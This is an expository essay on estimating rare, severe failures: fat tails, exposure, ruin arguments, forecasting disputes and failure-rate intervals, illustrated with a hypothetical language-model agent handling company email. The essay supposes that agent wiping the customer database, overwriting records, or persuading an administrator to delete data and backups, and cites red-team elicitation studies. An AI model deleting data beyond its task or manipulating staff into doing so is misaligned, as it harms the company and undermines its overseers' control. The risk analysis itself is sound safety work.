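# Estimating the risk of rare, severe failures, and deciding when to limit exposure instead

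## Failure rates, sizes of loss, fat tails and exposure

Tail risk is the risk of outcomes far beyond what people usually observe. It matters to insurers, bankers and safety engineers because a business or a machine can run well for years and then lose more in one event than it gained in all that time. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the example of the large "money center" banks, which in 1982 lost more money than they had made in their whole history. The same problem arises with systems built on large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. Such a system may fail very rarely per use, but people use it so often that very unlikely failures do occur.

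An analyst can try to estimate how likely a severe failure is and how large the loss would be. The analyst can also change the system so that the failure cannot happen, or so that the loss cannot exceed a fixed amount. Both approaches require distinguishing between several things that people commonly call "risk".

The example used throughout is a company that runs an agent, a language model that takes actions through other software as well as writing text. The agent answers the company's email and can read and change the customer database. It handles one million tasks a year, where a task is one email dealt with from start to finish. The figures in the example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

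### Failure rate and severity

The failure rate is the probability that one task, query or hour of use produces the failure in question. The agent has a different rate for each kind of failure. Suppose it sends a reply to the wrong customer once in 1,000 tasks and wipes the customer database once in ten million. In a year of 1,000,000 tasks, the company can expect 1,000 misdirected replies and 0.1 wipes, or one wipe every ten years on average. If tasks fail independently, the chance of at least one wipe in a given year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. Over ten years it is about 63%.

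Engineers often express failure rates as "nines of reliability". If p is the probability that a task goes right, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), so 99.9% is three nines, and each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. If only wipes count as failures, the agent has seven nines, yet the chance of a wipe is still almost one in ten every year. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) adds that nines don't measure how much damage a failure does. A game-playing program and a self-driving car may both have three nines, but the car is far more dangerous.

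Damage is the matter of severity, the size of the loss given that a failure has happened. The classic formula, which Hendrycks also uses, multiplies the probability of each hazard by its severity and adds up the results. For the agent, the expected yearly loss from one kind of failure is the number of tasks times the failure rate times the average severity. At $20 each, misdirected replies cost $20,000 a year. A wipe that costs $5 million, at 0.1 wipes a year, comes to $500,000. The larger risk by a factor of 25 is therefore one that the company will not see at all in nine years out of ten. (Some losses end the activity or allow no recovery. This is ruin, and an average handles it badly.)

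### Thin and fat tails

A single figure such as $5 million is a simplification, because the same kind of failure can cost very different amounts. When the agent changes data that it should have left alone, it may corrupt one telephone number or a price list that goes out to every customer. Severity is then a random quantity X, usefully described by the survival function S(x), the probability that a loss exceeds x. If S($10,000) = 0.01, one failure in a hundred costs more than $10,000. The tail is the part of this function at large x.

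In a thin-tailed distribution the survival function falls at least as fast as an exponential: each further step of the same length divides the probability by at least some fixed factor. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a review of forecasting methods, call a quantity fat-tailed if its survival function has the form

S(x) = L(x) · x^(−α)

where L(x) is a correction that hardly changes when a large x doubles. The exponent α is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the fatter the tail. Leaving L aside, doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. Taleb illustrates this with wealth. If one person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, one in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million and one in 4,000 more than $8 million, then each doubling divides the share by four, and α is 2. Under the normal distribution, the bell curve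 that describes human height, going from three standard deviations above the mean to six lowers the probability from 0.00135 to about one in a billion.

The table compares two possible distributions of the loss from one of the agent's mistaken changes to the database, both with an average of $2,000. The thin-tailed one is exponential, and the fat-tailed one is a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with a smallest loss of $1,000 and α = 2.

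| Chance that a loss exceeds | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 4 |
| $4,000 | 1 in 7.4 | 1 in 16 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 100 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 400 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 1 in 10,000 |

Losses above $2,000 or $4,000 are more common in the thin-tailed column. Taleb stresses that fatter tails make rare deviations more consequential without making large deviations more frequent in general. With 1,000 failures a year, the company would have a loss above $100,000 about once in ten years under the fat tail and practically never under the thin one. Very large losses also have no typical size under the fat tail. Losses above $100,000 average $102,000 in the exponential case and $200,000 in the Pareto case, and Pareto losses above $1 million average $2 million.

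The tail index α also determines which averages are finite. The average of X^p is called the moment of order p. The first moment is the mean, and the variance, which measures how widely values scatter around the mean, requires the second. Petropoulos and colleagues state that the moment of order p is finite only if α is greater than p. To see why the mean follows this rule, we can split the losses into bands, each running from some x to 2x. From one band to the next, the size of a loss doubles while its probability falls by a factor of 2^α, so the band's contribution to the mean changes by a factor of 2^(1−α). The sum of these contributions is finite at α = 2, where each band adds half as much as the one before, but infinite at α = 1, where infinitely many bands each add the same amount.

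The mean is therefore infinite when α is 1 or less. When α is above 1 and up to 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and the average of a sample may approach the true mean so slowly that, in the view of Petropoulos and colleagues, a million observations can be as weak a basis for a forecast as a single one. Above 2 both the mean and variance are finite, but the third and higher moments remain infinite until α exceeds 3. When α is only slightly above 1, a small error in fitting it to data can change the estimated mean a great deal. For a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of $1,000, the mean is $1,000 × α/(α − 1), which gives $2,000 at α = 2, $3,000 at 1.5 and $11,000 at 1.1. No company can lose an infinite sum, so an infinite mean in the model means that the real average depends heavily on whatever caps the loss, even if the only cap is the company's entire worth.

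Writers use these terms differently. Taleb calls anything with more extreme values than the normal distribution "thick-tailed", reserves "fat-tailed" for the extreme cases and power laws, and avoids "heavy-tailed" as ambiguous. Hendrycks writes "long-tailed". Vazquez (2022), in *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance*, counts as heavy-tailed both power laws and the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Here "fat-tailed" means that the survival function falls as a power of x, and "heavy-tailed" covers the wider group of distributions whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but it is not fat-tailed because all its moments are finite.

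In practically all the heavy-tailed distributions that people use, one item accounts for most of a very large total. Taleb illustrates this by comparing height with wealth. If two people's heights add up to 4.1 meters, each is most likely about 2.05 meters tall, but if their fortunes add up to $36 million, the most likely split is close to $35,999,000 and $1,000. Vazquez shows the same with sums of ten random values. When the values came from a thin-tailed triangular distribution, the sums followed a bell curve. When they came from lognormal or power-law distributions, the chance of a very large sum was nearly the same as the chance that the largest of the ten values was that large on its own.

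Two made-up sets of ten losses from the agent show what this looks like in a ledger.

| | Nine smaller losses ($) | Largest ($) | Total ($) | Largest as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed | 400, 700, 900, 1,200, 1,500, 1,900, 2,300, 2,700, 3,400 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25% |
| Fat-tailed | 1,000, 1,100, 1,300, 1,500, 1,700, 2,100, 2,700, 3,900, 6,700 | 78,000 | 100,000 | 78% |

The two sets of losses have similar medians, $1,700 and $1,900, but their means are $2,000 and $10,000. Before the $78,000 loss occurred, an accountant would have had little reason to treat the sets differently. Whether one loss dominates depends on the size of the others, which Vazquez illustrates with construction projects. A 30-day delay dominates when everything else is on time, but doesn't stand out in a project that is 300 days late because of ten delays of about that length.

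### The three parts of exposure

Exposure is what a system can lose and how it can lose it. Writers on risk mostly use the word more narrowly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In its example of a chemical plant, milder chemicals reduce the hazard, a site far from towns reduces the exposure, and protective clothing reduces the workers' vulnerability. Hendrycks makes a similar division and treats exposure as the amount of contact with a hazard. However slippery a wet floor is, more people will fall if more people cross it. For Taleb, exposure is a function F(X), the effect that an uncertain quantity X has on a particular person. If X is a share price, then F(X) for someone who holds an option on the share is the value of that option. The broader sense used here includes both contact and effect. It has three parts that a designer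 can change separately: the path to the harm, the number of occasions and the stake.

A path to a harm exists if some chain of steps leads from the agent's text to that harm. The obvious path to a lost database is a delete command that the agent sends through its own database account. Withdrawing the account's right to delete closes that path, but others may stay open. An account that can change records can also overwrite all of them with blanks. The agent could also email an administrator to ask for the data to be deleted, and the administrator might comply. The search for paths therefore has to start from the loss of data and work backward.

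The number of occasions is how many times the failure could happen. If the agent can change data during every task, it could wipe the database on any of the million emails a year, and the company can expect a wipe every ten years. Suppose that only 50,000 of those emails call for a change to the database. If the agent can change data only during those tasks, and the failure rate on them is still one in ten million, the company can expect a wipe every two hundred years.

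The stake is the largest loss possible on one occasion. Severity is the actual loss from a failure, which varies up to that limit. For example, restricting an account to the record of the customer who wrote in reduces the stake from the whole table of customer records to one record. Limiting the stake also makes S(x) zero beyond the limit, so every moment is finite whatever the distribution of losses below it. The yearly total can still exceed the limit, because losses add up across tasks. If a fault damages one record on every task, the company may eventually lose the whole table.

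Hendrycks writes the risk from a hazard as the product of probability, severity, exposure and vulnerability, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. The formula is a rough guide and applies to one hazard at a time. Total risk is the sum over all hazards, and Hendrycks thinks reducing it to zero is probably impossible.

### What nobody can measure and what can happen at all

The claim that a harm has a small probability we cannot measure well describes our knowledge, so more testing could make it false without any change to the agent. Whether the harm can happen at all depends instead on how the company has built the system. An engineer can often check this by reading the list of permissions, or by trying the delete command on a copy of the database, without knowing how often the agent would send that command.

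Suppose nobody can tell whether an agent would try to delete a company's database once in a million tasks or once in a billion. If the company runs a million tasks a year and lets the agent delete data, it can expect anything from one deletion a year to one in a thousand years. Giving the agent read-only access prevents these deletions, whatever the true rate is.

Taleb makes this argument in general terms. People cannot control an event X, but they often have a good deal of control over F(X), its effect on them, so gaps in their knowledge of X need not limit what they can do about its effects. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) proposes a test for fragility that requires no probability distribution. One hard knock damages a coffee cup more than many light ones that add up to the same force, and an observer can establish this without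 knowing how often hard knocks occur. The test concerns how fast harm grows with stress, which is a more detailed question than whether a path exists.

The cup is also an easier case than the agent, because everyone can see how a cup breaks. The routes from an incoming email to lost data run through permissions, backups, other programs and other people, and an engineer can check only the routes that somebody has thought of. Hendrycks warns that demonstrating a potentially catastrophic hazard does not show that the risk is high, since the risk also depends on how likely the system is to act that way. An engineer who finds that the agent can wipe the database still does not know how often to expect that.

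## Deciding what has to be estimated

Before measuring anything, the company has to decide what to estimate for each kind of failure. If the losses recur and stay below a modest limit, the failure rate is nearly all it needs to estimate. If a loss has no practical limit, the company also has to estimate its size. If one loss would end the company, no later income can make up for it, so the company should first find out whether that loss can happen.

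| Kind of loss | Example | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded and recurring | A reply goes to the wrong customer, at a cost of $20 | How often it happens |
| Open-ended | The agent makes a mistaken change to the database, at a cost of anything from $1,000 to many millions | How often it happens and how large the loss can be |
| Ruin | The agent destroys the customer data and every backup, and the company closes | Whether any path to it exists and, if so, the chance over the whole period of use |

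The sorting depends on the company as well as on the failure. A wipe that costs $5 million would close a small shop but only give a large bank a bad quarter. A loss can also be unbounded in practice even when its maximum is known. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) treats quantities with a remote ceiling, such as the number of victims of a catastrophe, as if they had none. The world's population limits the deaths in a war, but that limit is so far above the deaths in most wars that it hardly helps with planning.

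### Bounded losses

The yearly cost of misdirected replies is easy to estimate. Their count averages 1,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about 32, so in 19 years out of 20 the company pays between about $18,800 and $21,200. In general, when an analyst estimates a failure rate p from n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Taleb points out that such a count is well behaved whatever the distribution of the underlying quantity, because each case adds only a 0 or a 1.

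The cost of each failure may also vary, as long as it has an upper limit. If a misdirected reply can cost at most $200, then 1,000 of them cost at most $200,000. An upper limit on the failure rate then gives an upper limit on the expected loss.

These figures assume that failures are independent. If a faulty update sent every reply to the wrong customer for a day, the roughly 2,700 misdirected replies would cost $55,000. The limit on each reply would still hold, but the company would have to count that day as a single failure and estimate how often such days occur.

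### Binary forecasts and open-ended losses

The question "Will the agent damage the database next month?" has two possible answers. Taleb calls a forecast or payoff binary if it can take only two values, usually 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An open-ended payoff can take any value in a range with no limit on at least one side. Whether a referendum passes or a patient survives for a given period is binary, but the referendum's economic effect and the length of the patient's life are not. Taleb's examples of open-ended payoffs include war casualties, medical bills, market crashes and, in general, anything that an insurance contract covers.

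A person can be right about a binary question and still lose money. In one of Taleb's stories, a manager asks a trader whether the market will rise or fall. The trader says it will rise, and the manager is angry to discover that the trader has bet on a fall. The prediction and the bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. A rise is more likely, but the average change is a fall of 2.3%, so the bet on a fall is a good one.

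Morgan Stanley made a costlier mistake of this kind. According to Taleb, the bank tried in 2007 to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate with positions that gained money in a mild decline but lost money in a severe one. It lost $10 billion on these positions, even though it was right that the market would fall.

Taleb also gives a simplified version of a volatility-linked investment that failed in February 2018. It earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price movement in standard deviations, and its managers forecast that the average movement will be below 1. In one seven-day period the movements are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the investment gains 2. In another they are 0 on six days and 5 on the seventh, and the investment loses 18. The average movement is 0.71 in both periods, so the forecast is correct in both.

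The company would have the same trouble with a yearly forecast of whether the agent will cause "a serious data loss". Losses of $100,000 and $10 million would each count as a serious data loss, so the company could not tell from the forecast how much insurance to buy.

### Expected loss beyond a threshold

The obvious repair, multiplying a threshold K by the probability that a loss exceeds it, gives too low a figure because it treats every loss above K as a loss of exactly K. For losses above $100,000 that occur 0.1 times a year on average, it gives $10,000 a year. The size of the underestimate depends on how losses above $100,000 are distributed.

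Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss beyond K into two parts. With S(x) again standing for the probability that a loss exceeds x,

expected loss beyond K = K · S(K) + ∫ S(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

This follows from dividing every loss into one-dollar slices. Each loss above K contains the first K slices, which contribute K · S(K). A loss contains the slice at some x beyond K only if it reaches x, which happens with probability S(x). Adding up these probabilities for all the slices beyond K gives the integral.

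Now suppose that the tail beyond K is a power law with index α above 1, so that S(x) = S(K) · (K/x)^α. The integral comes to K · S(K)/(α − 1), and the sum of the two parts is

K · S(K) · (1 + 1/(α − 1)) = K · S(K) · α/(α − 1).

So the expected loss beyond the threshold K is α/(α − 1) times the product of K and the probability of exceeding it. This is exact for a pure Pareto distribution at any threshold above the smallest loss. Taleb proves that for fat-tailed distributions in general, the ratio of the expected loss to that product approaches α/(α − 1) as K grows. For thin-tailed distributions it approaches 1. Under the normal distribution, it is about 1.15 at the threshold exceeded by one value in 100 and 1.06 at the threshold exceeded by one in 10,000. Someone used to thin tails can therefore multiply threshold by probability for years without noticing the error.

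Here is the effect on the company's figures, always with an average of 0.1 losses a year above $100,000.

| α | α/(α − 1) | Expected yearly loss from losses above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 2 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | $30,000 |
| 1.15 | 7.7 | $77,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 | $110,000 |

No multiplier exists when α is 1 or below, because the mean is infinite. Taleb notes that the "80/20" distribution of wealth, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the property, has an α of about 1.16 and a multiplier above 7. He uses the result to dispute many psychologists' claim that people overestimate small probabilities, since a person who seems to exaggerate the chance of a flood may be allowing for its size.

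The multiplier rises steeply near α = 1, so uncertainty about α raises the expected loss. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the multiplier is 6 or 2.25, which averages 4.1. Using the average α of 1.5 gives a multiplier of 3.

The probability of a large loss can also fall while the expected loss from large losses rises. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution whose mean stays fixed while its spread σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, increases. With σ = 1, about 31% of losses exceed the mean, and they make up 69% of total losses. With σ = 3, fewer than 7% exceed it, and they make up 93%. If an update to the agent had this effect, a monthly count of above-average losses would drop by more than three quarters, and the company might well conclude that the update had made the agent safer.

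Taleb and colleagues show how an error in estimating a probability affects the estimated loss. Under a power law, the loss exceeded by a fraction p of failures is proportional to p^(−1/α). If the estimate of p is wrong by a factor of four, the estimated loss is wrong by a factor of 2 at α = 2 and by a factor of 16 at α = 0.5. The error in a probability can't exceed 1, but the corresponding loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, and the expected loss is infinite if α is low enough.

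The probability can still be useful. If α is known and above 1, the formula converts the chance of exceeding K into an expected loss. An analyst could also forecast the chance of exceeding several thresholds, such as $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, to trace part of S(x). Taleb objects that matching an open-ended payoff perfectly would take infinitely many yes-or-no bets, but a company deciding how much insurance to buy may not need a perfect match. It does need some idea of how fast the chances fall beyond the highest threshold, which it can't get from a single probability.

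### How a small chance accumulates

With ruin, the number of occasions matters as much as the chance on each. Let p be the probability that one task ruins the company. The company survives the task with probability 1 − p. If tasks are independent, it survives n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one ruinous failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−np). At p = one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 100,000 tasks, 50% after 693,000, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. At a million tasks a year, the company's agent would pass 50% in a little over eight months. An average of one failure per million tasks still leaves a 37% chance of none in the first million, because other runs of a million would contain two or more if the company could continue after the first.

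The formula holds only if p is known and constant. Suppose instead that the company thinks there is a 50% chance that no path to ruin exists, and a 50% chance that one exists and causes ruin with a probability of two in a million per task. The average chance per task is still one in a million, but the chance of ruin within a million tasks falls from 63% to 43%, and it never rises above 50% however long the agent runs. If a path exists, ruin is almost certain within ten million tasks, so nearly all of the uncertainty over that many tasks is about whether the path exists. This is a practical reason to ask whether ruin is possible before refining the estimate of p.

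### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a public policy rule on this arithmetic. Under their version of the precautionary principle, nobody should take an action that may severely harm public health or the environment unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. The people who propose the action have to show that it is.

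Taleb and colleagues argue that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They reason that if it is reasonable to accept a tiny chance of ruin once, perhaps one in ten thousand, it is just as reasonable to accept it again after surviving. But with any fixed chance p above zero, the probability of surviving n times, (1 − p)^n, approaches zero as n grows, so someone who keeps accepting the risk is eventually ruined with probability 1.

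They also argue that if we measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, harm that lasts forever is infinite. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can balance it. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis, which weighs gains and losses by their probabilities, fails for such risks, and that the only acceptable way to manage them is to avoid the action or change it so that it can no longer lead to ruin.

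Taleb and colleagues restrict this rule to harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through a whole system. They want ordinary risk management for everything else, including fat-tailed risks that stay local. They exempt small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident can be terrible for a region without threatening the world, but they would apply the rule to large amounts. They also exempt vaccines. They argue that the rule covers genetically modified crops, because these can crossbreed with wild plants and nobody could undo the spread.

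They also answer the objection that this reasoning would stop anyone from crossing a road. One pedestrian's death doesn't cause others, so the risk stays local, and pedestrians can look before they cross. They write that overreacting to a local risk usually does more harm than good, like dangerous surgery for a benign growth. Even when the threat of ruin is real, they prefer removing its source to adding a new intervention, which may bring its own systemic risks.

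By these standards, losing one company's database is a local harm. Taleb and colleagues think that whether a person "bets the farm" is largely a matter of that person's own preferences, and presumably they would think the same of a firm. The company can still use the arithmetic of repeated exposure without accepting that cost-benefit analysis fails or that the burden of proof has shifted.

### Problems with the argument

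The proof that ruin is certain requires that the yearly chance of ruin stay fixed, or at least not shrink too fast. If the chance of ruin in year t is p_t, the chance of surviving forever is the product of all the (1 − p_t). As long as no p_t equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of all the p_t is finite. Suppose the chance is 1% in the first year and halves every year. The sum is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%, and the chance of ever being ruined is just under 2%.

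Ruin can be certain eventually even if the chance of it shrinks every year. This happens if the chance is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, because the sum of these chances grows without limit. But the chance that ruin has happened is only about 7% after a thousand years, and it doesn't reach 50% for more than 10²⁹ years. A company that plans to use an agent for five years can ignore this kind of certainty, but it needs to know the chance of ruin over those five years. That chance is over 99% for an agent with a chance of one in a million per task, and one in 200,000 for an agent with a chance of one in a trillion. Under the rule that any risk of ruin is as good as inevitable, the company would treat these two agents alike.

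The chance of a severe failure per task does not shrink on its own. If use of the agent doubles every year, that chance has to fall to a quarter of its previous value each year for the yearly chance of a severe failure to halve. A company that claims its yearly risk is falling this fast should be able to say what is reducing the chance per task.

More fundamentally, the argument from infinite harm can't rank plans that all carry some chance of ruin. If ruin is infinitely bad, a plan with a 10% chance of it and a plan with a one-in-a-trillion chance both have infinite expected harm, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the second. Almost everyone, surely including Taleb and colleagues, would prefer it, but to justify that choice they would have to compare the probabilities directly.

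Doing nothing is also an option, and it is seldom free of risk. The company could switch the agent off and have clerks answer the email, but clerks can also delete a database. Or it could stop answering email and lose its customers. When every option carries some chance of ruin, a rule against options that risk ruin forbids all of them. Taleb and colleagues face this difficulty when they respond to the argument that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine. They reply that this is like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and that hunger has other causes and other remedies. If they are right about the remedies, that answers the argument about crops, but it doesn't help when the alternatives are dangerous too.

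They do offer a way to set some risks aside. The Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, so they treat the chance that such a variation ends life as practically zero. This is sensible, but it is an estimate of a probability. If they can make one for natural variations, it is hard to see why others may not make similar estimates for new technologies, with much wider margins for error.

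For the company, this suggests closing any path to ruin that it can close cheaply. Where a path has to stay open, the company can put an upper bound on the chance of ruin over the whole period of use and compare it with the chance under the alternatives. That comparison requires estimating a very small probability, and people still disagree about how far this is possible.

### The dispute over forecasting

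Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is known for running forecasting tournaments. Participants state probabilities for yes-or-no questions that will soon be settled. Organizers grade them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) warned that yes-or-no predictions are poor stand-ins for real exposures, whose payoffs vary. They later disagreed about what follows from that.

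During the COVID-19 pandemic, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, criticized both the forecasters who had predicted a single number of deaths and the people who complained when those predictions failed. They argued that deaths from past pandemics have a tail index (α) below 1, so there is no finite mean to forecast. They suggested treating any variable with an α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice, because sample averages are unreliable even when α is well above 1. For an α of about 1.13, they estimated that it takes 10¹⁴ observations to match the reliability of 30 from a normal distribution. At 1,000 database failures a year, the company would need a hundred billion years to collect that many.

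The chance of exceeding a threshold is much easier to forecast, which they think is why tournaments ask about it. They called the use of tournaments to assess tail risks a "masquerade". They argued that managing a risk requires studying the shape of the tail, and that when survival is at stake, one needs evidence that an action is harmless before taking it. They conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous, and limited their demand to systemic risks that multiply, as an infection does.

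Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments never had that purpose. The US intelligence community had funded them to improve analysts' judgments about near-term events, and the organizers chose questions whose answers seemed between 10% and 90% likely. On more than 400 questions over four years, Tetlock's program had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than its competitors', which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

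The main counterargument from Tetlock and colleagues is that anyone can describe a way in which a new technology might end the world. Their examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If no one may judge such stories by how probable they are, any group with a frightening story can veto any technology. Screening the stories requires probability judgments, even if nobody writes down a number. Formulas about fat tails do not determine how improbable a story has to be before we may ignore it.

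To show how much better judgment could help, they drew illustrative curves based on rough results from the tournaments. A superforecaster who wants to catch half of all real threats also raises false alarms on 16% of the harmless cases, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. To catch 99% of the real threats, they raise false alarms on 90% and 96% of the harmless cases. These last figures weaken the case for Tetlock's side, because someone who must not miss a threat would gain very little from the better forecaster, and avoiding a miss matters most when the result could be ruin.

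Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. Nobody had tested the methods on such events, and they write that neither side knows how rare events must be before the methods stop improving judgments. They also accept that anyone who wants to assess tails needs forecasts of whole distributions, and scoring rules that heavily penalize forecasters for assigning almost no probability to something that then happens.

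In their rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues said their earlier papers already covered most of these points. They argued that skill at predicting the chance of exceeding a threshold provides no information about the expected loss beyond it. They also asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Tetlock's side had asked what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

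The first change might make no difference and the second a great deal. If the shape of the tail stays the same and α is above 1, the expected loss beyond a threshold is proportional to the probability of exceeding it, so going from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected loss by ten. The claim that the probability provides no information about the loss is therefore too strong. But the probability can mislead when the shape also changes, as in the lognormal example, where large losses became both rarer and more costly, and a tournament score doesn't show whether the shape has changed.

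Tetlock's side has the stronger argument about frivolous alarms. The rejoinder dismisses "false positives" as not a useful concept in risk and insurance, but doesn't explain how to reject a bad story without judging its probability. The test in the earlier papers, whether the harm could be systemic, rejects many stories. But someone still has to decide whether a modified plant or a new particle accelerator could cause systemic harm, and for a new technology the answer may be uncertain. The company can often test a story directly. For example, an engineer can try out a claimed path from an email to the backups on a copy of the system. But no such test can show whether the agent will persuade an administrator to delete the backups, so the company has to judge the probability, in a range where even Tetlock doubts that forecasters have much skill.

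### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) derived an infinity like the one in the argument from ruin, but in a different way. In standard economic models, an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. People also have to infer from limited data how widely future outcomes may vary, and a forecast that accounts for this uncertainty has a fatter tail. As disasters get worse, their probability falls only as a power of their scale, while the value of an extra dollar in them rises exponentially. The probability-weighted value of an extra dollar, summed over all disasters, is therefore infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up any amount today for a little more consumption in that future.

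Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem and described it as a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations with potentially unlimited losses. He knew that a modeler can remove the infinity by assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum, but the answer then depends on the minimum. In his version, the minimum is 1% of present consumption if society values its survival at the rate economists commonly use for a single human life, and 0.1% if it values its survival ten times as highly. Nobody knows the right figure, and the recommended policy may depend on it.

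The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he gives the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's assumptions imply that society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000), but real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also examined declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that the tail of the distribution was not fat enough for the theorem to apply at ordinary levels of risk aversion. These data are weak evidence about disasters worse than any they include.

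Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied to the first of these papers that he cared more about the basic ideas than about their mathematical form. He added that Nordhaus used the same kind of formula for the value of consumption in his own models, so if the formula gives absurd answers in extreme cases, Nordhaus's results also depend on an uncertain assumption. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

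Nordhaus offers a test, rather than a rule, that the company can use. A city deciding how far buildings must be from a fault line might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the distance barely changes, the tail doesn't matter to the decision. If it changes a lot but then settles, the tail matters and the analysis still works. If it keeps growing, there is what Nordhaus calls "strong tail dominance", the situation that the dismal theorem describes.

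The table shows the test applied to the cost of one mistaken database change. All three tails are Pareto distributions with a minimum loss of $1,000. Each column leaves out losses above a limit, and the limit rises from one column to the next.

| α | Average, counting losses up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,980 | $1,998 | $2,000 |
| 1.15 | $3,800 | $4,900 | $5,700 |
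| 1 | $4,600 | $6,900 | $9,200 |

At α = 2, the company can ignore losses above $100,000 and miss only 1% of the expected loss. At α = 1.15, the expected loss is finite, at $7,700, but an analysis that includes losses up to $10 million still misses a quarter of it. At α = 1, the average keeps growing as larger losses are included, so the most the company can lose determines the expected loss, much as the assumed minimum of consumption determines the result in Weitzman's model.

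## Estimating a failure rate from tests, including tests with no failures

Suppose the company wants to know how often the agent deletes a customer's record without being asked. It can run the agent on a sample of emails and count those deletions, but this method works well only for common failures, not rare ones.

### From a definition to an interval

The company first has to define the failure precisely enough that two people looking at the same task would agree on whether it occurred. The definition has to settle, for example, whether deleting a duplicate record counts. The company also has to choose a unit for the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that safety-related failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at takeoff and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a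 rate per hour. For the agent, the natural unit is one task.

The company then chooses the population of tasks that the rate will describe, here the million emails that customers will send next year. Nobody can sample those yet, so the company uses last year's emails and accepts that next year's may differ. Emails that testers wrote to provoke a deletion are a different population. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a harm rate depends on how testers try to elicit the harm and how they score it, as well as on the model.

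Provocative tests are still useful for telling a safe model from an unsafe one. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000. But the company cannot tell from the share of attacks that succeed how often ordinary emails will lead to deletions.

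Next, the company draws emails at random, runs the agent on each with a copy of the database, and judges the results. Deletions are easy to judge because a program can compare the database before and after. A person or another language model has to judge whether a reply was misleading.

The last step is to compute an interval. If the agent wrongly deletes a record in 3 of 10,000 tests, the best estimate is 300 deletions a year, but another 10,000 emails might have produced one deletion or six. The usual exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5% of sets of 10,000 tests would produce three failures or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would produce three or more. Here the interval runs from about 62 to 876 deletions a year, which excludes a dozen a year and several thousand.

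### The rule of three

Now suppose the agent deletes nothing in 10,000 tests. The same method gives a best estimate of zero, which nobody should rely on. The company can still ask how high the rate could be without making this result surprising.

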